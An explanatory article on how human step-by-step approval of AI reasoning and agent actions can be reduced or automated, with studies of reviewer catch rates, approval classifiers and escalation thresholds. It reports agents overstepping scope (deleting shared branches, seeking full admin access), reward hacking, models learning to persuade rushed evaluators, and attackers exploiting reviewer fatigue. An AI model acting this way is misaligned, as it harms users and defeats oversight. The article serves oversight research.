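# Reducing step-by-step human validation of AI reasoning, and how far validation can be automated

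## What it means to approve an AI system's reasoning step by step

In step-by-step human validation, a person reviews each step of an AI system's reasoning, or each action it is about to take, and accepts or rejects it. Researchers who train language models on mathematics pay annotators to mark solutions line by line. Companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that can use tools to run code, change files or send messages, have the agents ask for approval before they act. Both practices require human attention at every step. Agents now work for hours on a single task, and developers are looking for ways to reduce the attention required without losing the benefits of human review.

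Consider a programmer who asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches sit on the programmer's own machine (local branches), others on a server that the whole team uses (remote branches). The request comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, which draws on a log of real incidents. In this one the agent listed the remote branches, wrote a text pattern to pick some of them out, and issued a command to delete the matches. With some plausible reasoning filled in around those commands, a person could have said yes or no at five points:

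| What the agent thinks or does | Is it correct? | Is it permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that "old" means no changes for 90 days | Doubtful: the request gives no cut-off | Nothing to permit yet |
| Lists the branches on the shared server | Yes | Yes: it only reads |
| Reasons that the pattern picks out only old branches | Anyone can check this against the list | Nothing to permit yet |
| Deletes every match on the server | Yes, if the pattern was right | No: the programmer may have meant only local branches |
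| Reports that the clean-up is finished | Yes, if the deletions went through | Yes |

Each row is a *step*, meaning one unit of reasoning or one action that someone can judge on its own. The whole sequence is a *trajectory*. *Validation* means deciding whether a step is acceptable, and a person, a model or a program can do it. Under *per-step approval*, no step takes effect until a person has accepted it. *Oversight intensity* is the share of steps that a person examines and how carefully they examine each one.

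The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to start each step on a new line so that annotators would have clear units to mark. Anthropic's automatic checker treats several commands chained together as one action, because judging them separately could hide what they do together.

### Correct steps and permitted steps

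In mathematics, whether to approve a step depends only on whether it is correct. One problem on Lightman and colleagues' labelling screen leads to the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) and then to 5x = 6x − 14. If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7 instead, the line would be wrong no matter who had asked for it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave annotators a working definition of a seriously bad step as one that contains false information or that must be undone to reach the right solution. A model can make such a step and still get the right answer. One of the paper's models was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

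An agent's actions also need authorisation, because they change things that belong to somebody. The deletion in the table may be a correct command, remove only dead branches and serve the programmer's purpose, but it still fails because the programmer never said that the shared server was included. Anthropic's documentation for the agent strictly separates actions the user authorised from those merely related to the user's goal. To lift the block on a dangerous action, a user has to name both the action and the particular thing that makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the history of a branch on the server) does not lift the block until the user also names the branch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from inside the company, in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent sought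 a role with full administrative control, which would have provided much more than the requested access.

An agent can also produce incorrect work while taking only permitted actions. For example, a user might ask for a fix to the date calculation in one file, and the agent might edit only that file but get leap years wrong.

The two questions also call for different evidence. A checker can judge a line of algebra from that line and whatever came before it. To judge a deletion, it needs to know what the user said, who owns the branch and what the user would have said if asked, which sometimes only the user can settle. A machine can therefore take over more of the first question than of the second. Even correctness is harder to judge outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single agent action often can't be clearly judged right or wrong, so researchers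 have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome. One way to do this is a *rollout*, in which the system continues from the step in question, usually several times, to see where it ends up.

### Where human judgement comes in

A person can judge a step during a model's training, just before an action takes effect, or after the work is finished.

In training, the judgement takes the form of a *step label*, which records whether one step is correct. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label steps positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering awkward cases such as a step that is technically valid but subtly misleading. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and used only the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. These labels don't prevent any action, because the solutions are already written and nobody is going to act on them. Their effect comes later, when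 a model learns from them. That model is often a *verifier*, a model or program that judges steps or whole solutions. A learned verifier that scores each step is called a *process reward model* (PRM).

*Process supervision* gives training feedback on each step, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a regime in between, with a label at every k-th step. The paper makes clear that without labels, the learner can still see every step but isn't told which ones are valid. Supplying those labels can require a human expert or a formal proof checker.

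A live gate can apply to a single step. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent stops and waits for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer with the old branches would have seen the delete command before it ran. A gate can also apply to a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. One approval then covers many steps that the user has not seen. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default. In this mode, most of the risky actions are reviewed by an *approval classifier*, a model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a human approver. Passing a step from such a validator back to a person is called *escalation*.

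Any gate, whoever operates it, can let a bad step through (a *miss*) or stop a good one (a *false alarm*). Its *catch rate* is the share of bad steps it stops, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good steps it stops. Neither rate means much without the other, because a gate that blocks every step catches all the bad ones but lets no work through.

Most programmers already review each other's work after it is done. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the user reads through the changes afterwards. Anthropic reports that engineers at Adobe and Nuro let agents run and then receive finished pull requests, which are proposals to merge a batch of changes into the shared code. A reviewer at that point sees each step in context and can easily undo a bad edit to a file if the system has kept earlier versions. Deleted remote branches are harder to restore, because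 that depends on somebody still having a copy.

These arrangements can supply data for one another. For instance, a company that keeps the approvals and rejections from a live gate can train its next agent on them.

### The case for supervising process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, made an early and influential argument in April 2022 for having people judge the steps. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers tune the whole system for a good final result without asking what the parts mean. At the other, people break a task into pieces they understand and supervise each piece. They pointed out that people trust much of what they do because they understand the parts. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by,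 but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well.

The first argument for judging individual steps is that some tasks have no usable outcomes to train on. A developer can train a system to keep people watching videos because the result arrives in minutes, but cannot wait thirty years for each data point to train one on the long-term consequences of a policy. People can still supervise a forecast or a policy analysis if they can judge its steps on their merits.

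The second argument is that feedback on steps discourages gaming. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and a capable enough optimiser will raise it by whatever route is easiest, including corrupting the sensors or institutions that produce it. Uesato and colleagues explained why feedback on steps helps. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for its users' total reported satisfaction. It can do well by nudging them towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. If a user instead rates each action by itself, a later change of taste doesn't affect the rating of the earlier nudge, so the assistant gains nothing by causing that change. This doesn't make raters better at spotting a nudge, however, and a rater who likes the look of one will still approve it. The protection also weakens if raters judge a step by how things turned out, because their ratings then depend on the outcome again.

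Both arguments depend on dividing long tasks into short pieces that make sense by themselves, which Stuhlmüller and Byun called the fundamental problem to solve. This may not always be possible. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of computer chip layouts, which a system can optimise for power consumption and area, while a person approving each design step would need detailed expert knowledge. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that a large modular system is easier to debug than one optimised for a stated result, and thought scarce human supervision might be more useful for specifying the outcome better. That objection is fair where someone can measure the outcome, but it is of little help with the thirty-year forecast.

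Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained to imitate full human solutions, both on primary-school word problems. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among correctly answered problems, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. Raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The problem is probably worse outside mathematics, because a bad step in a sum seldom helps a model reach the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may well raise reported satisfaction.

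Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect their approach to prevail by default. They conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure. A team may start by breaking a task into meaningful parts, but as it adjusts them all to improve one overall number, the parts soon stop being meaningful in isolation. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. As a defence, they sketched a system with an internal evaluator that rejects any change that would blur a component's role, but they admitted that it looked fragile. A commenter asked why anyone under pressure to improve the overall number would install such an evaluator.

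In reasoning, practice has mostly gone the way they feared. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct final answers and a fixed output format, but not the content of the reasoning. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For reasoning tasks, the company avoided learned reward models, whether they judged steps or outcomes, because such models invite *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not want. It had tried process reward models early on and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, let alone judge one. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping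 to one language, and accepted slightly worse performance.

Process supervision is still used, but in a secondary role. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes process reward models as central to improving a trained model's answers by using more computation on each question. *VeriGate* (2026) attempts to combine outcome rewards, which are reliable but don't assess individual steps, with learned step rewards, which assess each step but less reliably.

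Developers have also found a safety reason not to grade reasoning steps during training. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. A model whose reward depends on that text may learn to write whatever satisfies the grader, so the company has a policy against grading it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company broke this policy by mistake while training several released models, and that it found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns similar lapses at Anthropic. Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 argument was about systems built from separate parts with separate jobs, so it does not directly contradict OpenAI's policy. But it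 did not allow for the way that labelling steps can conflict with keeping a readable record of a model's reasoning.

### Too many steps

Agents' actions are hard to approve one by one because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) among the company's business customers and other developers. A Claude model estimated that 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the steps multiply, and partly to experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, giving agents more freedom.

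At ten seconds per approval, a person would need more than eight hours to approve an agent's 3,000 steps, and people who answer prompt after prompt tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue). Yet if each step has a one in a thousand chance of being bad, independently of the others, a 3,000-step run has about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad step.

That leaves three options. People can check fewer steps, which makes the choice of steps very important. They can have a machine check the steps, using a verifier for reasoning or an approval classifier for actions, and escalate the doubtful cases. Or developers can train the agent to need no check, which requires *transfer*, meaning that reasoning or judgement people validated in one setting stays sound in another where nobody approves the steps.

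## How reliably people validate steps

An automatic validator that makes mistakes can still be worth using if it stops more bad steps than the people it replaces. Judging whether it does requires knowing how many bad steps those people stop. Anthropic published an unflattering estimate of this for agents' actions in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

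Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported how often one side caught what the other let through, and the rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
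| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one swapped command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, which may explain part of the drop.

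None of the testers in the experiment had their own code at stake, and a developer might read a command aimed at their own database more carefully. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for either side, so the 89% can't be weighed against the number of safe commands wrongly flagged. The commands were also plainly dangerous to anyone who read them, whereas many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 128 requests built around such cases, in which the user's goal is clear but the scope or risk of the action is not. Finally, the testers represent typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic conceded in its earlier engineering post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

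People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They also approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, a false alarm rate of about 6%. Nearly a third of the overreach they let through was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind.

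Yan's participants also had nothing real at stake, so the artificial setting cannot fully explain the testers' poor result. But the two tasks differed in several other ways. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused.

### Inattention or harmless prompts

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic reported 93% in an earlier post. The company interprets the high approval rate as a sign that people click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

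The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are inattentive or most prompts are harmless. If 3% of prompts are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. The researchers in the swapped-prompt experiment could distinguish the two because they knew which prompt was bad, and their result points clearly to inattention. But people are probably inattentive because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading one properly takes eight seconds, roughly the time Yan's participants spent on each decision, a perfectly attentive user would read for more than two hours to stop a single bad command. Many users have decided that this is not worth the effort. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 97% covers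 only the prompts that people had left switched on.

Developers' own accounts fit this mixture. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. They were least likely to do this when the action was reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%) and most likely when it was accessing the internet or a connected tool (36%), so they ration their attention by risk to some extent. Other answers fit sensible rationing less well. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did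 not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

"Approval fatigue" is a slightly misleading name for this. Tiredness may explain why the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed more than four in five dangerous commands near the start. A learned expectation that the next prompt will be fine explains both. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) saw how quickly such an expectation forms. They gave 36 programmers an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its tests and sometimes passed them with a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but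 one short task is too short to tire anyone.

Rest breaks help a tired reviewer but do little for an alert one who has correctly learned that reading prompts is almost never useful.

### How large a unit people should review

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often than permission requests, describe the work in ordinary language, and deal with something the user already has an opinion about.

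This figure measures how often users disagree with a plan, not how often they catch a flawed one. A user may reject a safe plan because they would have built the feature differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, argues that permission systems should separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The 39% does show that people engage with plans, but Anthropic has published no measure of how many flawed plans they accept that is comparable to the swapped-prompt experiment.

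Asking people less often is not enough by itself to make their checks more reliable. In Yan's study, a model approved routine actions for a second group, who answered only ten prompts, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of those cases, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, such as "ask me before spending money", and faced about 11 prompts each. They approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that ruled on everything. Yan assigned some of the third group later and not at random, so the comparison is loose, but it does not support the idea that people check more carefully when they have fewer prompts to answer.

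The contents of the larger unit seem to matter more. A plan to delete stale branches looks just as good when the agent's text pattern also matches a branch that the team still needs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with an agent that operates a web browser. The full record of its steps was so long that people missed small errors with large effects. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log showed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

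The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A list comparing the task's requirements with the agent's assumptions worked best. The ranking is only suggestive with so few participants, but it makes sense because a competent agent is likely to go wrong in its unstated assumptions, and often only the user can correct them. The researchers then built a full interface on this idea and tested it on 12 more people. These participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed errors.

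Developers say they would rather review an agent's work at intervals than check every command or wait for the finished product. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. At a milestone, the reviewer usually has a batch of changed code to read. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect such changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. However, more than half of the same developers found large changes across several files hard to check, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write.

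### Finding errors in reasoning and code

Validating a line of reasoning takes more work than reading a command, because the reviewer has to follow it. People miss a fair number of errors even in school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge worked solutions of four to seven steps, most with one planted mistake. People who read the steps as plain text were right 73.5% of the time and took about a minute per problem. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram were right 85.6% of the time and were slightly quicker. Both groups scored lower than someone would have by calling every solution wrong, which would have been right about 90% of the time because nine in ten solutions in the pool contained an error.

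Programmers do worse on code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a model, which are statements of what must be true at some point in a program. Their accuracy was 74% on correct assertions and 49% on incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. This is a problem for validation because a validator's main job is to stop incorrect assertions.

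Dissanayake and colleagues recorded where such checks fail. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Across all tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness was not the main problem. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In another five, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

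Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. A company therefore cannot find its bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Programming skill also helped, with the six beginners fixing 17% of defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

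Expertise does not remove the problem in mathematics, where the errors are subtler. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level proof problems, several mathematicians independently graded model-written answers to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct. They gave the same grade for progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of comparisons. They agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether an answer contained faulty logic, and in each disagreement at least one grader was wrong. Some graders were working outside their speciality, and whoever set a question would probably grade it more reliably. Still, step-by-step validation depends on spotting faulty logic, and the graders agreed on that much less often than on the end result. A verifier trained on a single expert's labels will learn some of this noise.

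### Whether AI critics help

A model might point out errors that people miss. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code for human reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as mixed: the critic beat individual people, but a person working with it did not beat the critic alone.

Later work on proofs is more encouraging, though much of it rests on reviewers' impressions. The human judges who graded model-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) began to receive automatic summaries of possible issues after several hundred proofs, and reported that they found errors faster and more accurately. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained experts confirmed 26. In the other three, the AI judge had compared the proof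 with a longer human one and treated a missing case as a gap, although the theorem did not require that case. Checking a specific complaint is much easier than searching a whole proof for errors, so having experts review only the flagged proofs saves them a lot of time. However, they then seldom see the errors that the AI judge missed. In this study, they read 18 of the 371 proofs that it had classed as valid but different in approach.

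Automatic graders can match experts closely on average but still be unreliable on individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.93 or better, but the paper recommends using it alongside human checking when the grade of an individual proof matters.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what a critic should show people who are judging whether a model's sentences are factually accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on those sentences. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right and clearly worse where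 it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Total accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest.

Some time later, more practised raters from the same pool scored 82.7% unaided. The evidence no longer helped them, and the version with the verdict and a confidence score lowered their scores. Kaufman and Murali likewise found that written explanations gave their programmers no overall benefit. Giving reviewers evidence seems safer than giving them a conclusion, but a company would have to keep measuring whether it still helps, because both the reviewers and the models change.

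### What long supervision does to the supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper on industrial control, "Ironies of Automation". When automation takes over the routine work, people are left to watch for its failures, but they lose the practice and the awareness of the situation that they need in order to step in. As the system improves, its failures become rarer and operators are less prepared for each one.

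Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and claim more strongly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They combine two effects. Attention can lapse within a single session, as the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests, while skill fades over months or years as people stop doing the work they are supposed to judge. The evidence for lapses of attention is much stronger. For the loss of skill, they rely largely on research into other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' own reports. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than the others, but a single session cannot show how one person's ability changes over several years.

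They also describe how poor approvals can spread. If a developer trains the next agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write smoothly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had already shown something similar in 2024. Language models they trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators with limited time that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves.

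Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include reviewing in batches, rotating between tasks, practicing regularly without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving a reviewer who misses them a break or retraining. This would turn Anthropic's swapped prompt into a routine procedure and let a company measure how often its reviewers catch errors in its own work, which approval rates can't show. It is less certain that planted errors would also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' small sample, the alertness that followed a visible failure had mostly gone after one correct task, so a company might have to plant errors very often, and each one would take up some of the reviewers' attention.

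## How many steps need a human check

Because reviewers' attention is limited, a company must decide how many steps to leave unexamined, and a short formula shows what it gives up.

### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*. People check a share *f* of the steps and catch a share *c* of the bad ones they check. Each step then leaves an uncaught error with probability *e*(1 − *fc*), and the chance that a trajectory of *n* steps leaves none is

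(1 − *e*(1 − *fc*))^*n*

For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Steps checked | Catch rate | Chance of no uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| All | 15% | 43% |
| Half | 90% | 58% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of about 15%. Reviewers with that rate would read 100 prompts to raise the chance of a clean run by six percentage points. Careful reviewers who read only half the steps would do much better.

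Longer tasks undo these gains. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and people check every step with a 90% catch rate, a 1,000-step task has a 37% chance of finishing with no uncaught errors, the same as a 100-step task with no checks. Using a more accurate agent can replace much of the checking. At an error rate of 0.2%, 100 unchecked steps have an 82% chance of being error-free. To match that with the weaker agent, people with a 90% catch rate would have to check 89% of its steps.

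Many companies limit how many steps an AI takes without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step has a 1% chance of error, ten unchecked steps will all be correct about 90% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that reviewers choose steps at random, and that every error they catch gets fixed. None of these assumptions quite holds for real agents.

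An agent that misreads a date format at step 3 may base forty later steps on the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes this spread, in which one error influences several later events, from the accumulation of errors that comes with more steps. When errors cluster, more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts from the same average error rate, but the runs with errors do more damage. An early check is then more useful than a late one because it can prevent the whole cluster.

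Reviewers can also do much better than checking steps at random. Suppose a tenth of the steps contain 80% of the errors. Checking only those steps, at a 90% catch rate, gives a 76% chance of a clean run over 100 steps. Checking a random tenth gives 39%. The ability to pick out doubtful work may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

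When a reviewer rejects a step, the agent tries something else, and the second attempt can be wrong too. A realistic value of *c* therefore counts only errors that are caught and then correctly fixed.

### When more checking catches less

In the table, the catch rate stays the same however many steps people check. Suppose instead that attention is limited, so the catch rate falls as people check more steps, with *c* = 0.9 − 0.8*f*. Someone who checks very few steps catches almost 90% of the errors in those steps, and someone who checks them all catches 10%. The share of all errors caught is *fc* = 0.9*f* − 0.8*f*², which peaks at about 25% when people check about 56% of the steps. Checking one step in eight catches 10% of all errors, the same share as checking every step. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a curve for people reviewing agents.

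Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored the same idea in a simulation. An automatic checker scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. Many of the actions were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. The reviewer caught every dangerous action it was passed until it had done a fixed number of reviews. Each further review made it 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a floor of 20%.

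With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39% to 22%. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the paper's assumption about how reviewers tire.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, one guard escalated 88% of routine actions, and after 50 harmless actions its reviewer was so tired that the malicious one got through 40% of the time. A guard that escalated only 26% kept the attacker's success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that, its reviewer tired too, so escalating less delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

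It is unclear how closely real reviewers resemble this one. Checking more steps catches fewer bad ones only if the catch rate falls enough to outweigh the extra checks. For someone who checks twice as many steps, it would have to fall by more than half. The testers did worse late in a session, but even a weak late check stops some bad commands. It does harm only if it takes attention away from a more dangerous step. Yan's participants gained nothing from having fewer prompts, so extra checks are perhaps more likely to reduce the total caught with hundreds of prompts than with a dozen.

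A company can look for signs that reviewers are approving steps without checking them carefully, even if it doesn't know which steps were bad. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's operations become more complex.

### When an agent should ask

If people check only some steps, the agent or an automatic checker has to choose which ones to escalate. Let *p* be the probability that a particular step is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *h* the chance that the person would catch the error, and *k* the cost of asking. Asking prevents an average loss of *phL*, so it is worthwhile when

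*phL* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k*/(*hL*)

If an error in a step would cost $1,000, a reviewer catches half of such errors, and each review costs $2 of the reviewer's time, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. The agent should therefore ask for a review even when it is 99.5% sure the step is right. If an error would cost only $10, the threshold rises to 40%.

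A less reliable reviewer should get fewer questions, because each one is less likely to catch an error. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold in the $1,000 example rises to about 1.5%. Improving the prompt or finding a better reviewer may make more sense than accepting that threshold.

The cost of asking includes more than the reviewer's time. The reviewer may stop a good step, which delays the work. If this happens on 6% of good steps and each delay costs $10, the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 0.5%. If attention is limited, each question also makes the reviewer a little worse at answering later ones. That loss belongs in *k* too, although it is hard to estimate in dollars.

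In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, a choice researchers call the reject option. If a correct answer carries no penalty, the system should reject whenever its probability of error exceeds the penalty for rejecting divided by the penalty for an error. This is the same rule with *h* set to 1, which assumes that the person who takes over never makes a mistake.

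Work on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) trained a classifier together with a component that decides when to hand a case to an expert, using records of the expert's decisions. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the expert has no downside, the best policy is to hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the model to get it right. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert, and then deferring gains nothing. In the branch-deletion example, the programmer could easily say whether the request covered the shared server but might be no better than the agent at judging the text pattern, so asking about the server would be much more useful.

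Both methods need good estimates of who is likely to be right. Allen Ren and colleagues (2023) used a method that relies less on the model's own confidence, called *conformal prediction*, to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next actions for the robot and scores each one. To set a cut-off, the researchers collect example situations in which a person has marked the correct action, and find a score that the correct action passes in, say, 90% of them, with a small correction for the limited number of examples. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores above the cut-off. It carries out the action if only one remains, and otherwise asks for help. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one might keep both options and ask which bowl to use.

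The kept set will contain the correct action about 90% of the time even if the scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right. With poor scores, the robot just keeps more options and asks more often. But the 90% is an average over situations like the examples, so the robot might do much worse with one kind of request, and the guarantee no longer holds if its tasks change. Coding agents regularly move between unfamiliar projects, so their developers would need to collect new examples often.

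An agent's progress can also show when it needs help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a model that hands over to a stronger one partway through its reasoning. The model learns from labelled trajectories to estimate its chance of success, updates that estimate as it works, and hands over when the estimate drops below a threshold that changes as the work goes on. Shaikh proves that this type of policy is optimal under certain independence assumptions.

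### When the agent's confidence is wrong

These thresholds are of little use if the agent misjudges its own chance of error. If the agent in the $1,000 example estimates that chance at 0.3% when it is really 3%, it never asks for a check, because its estimate is below the 0.4% threshold. Yet each $2 check would prevent an average loss of $15.

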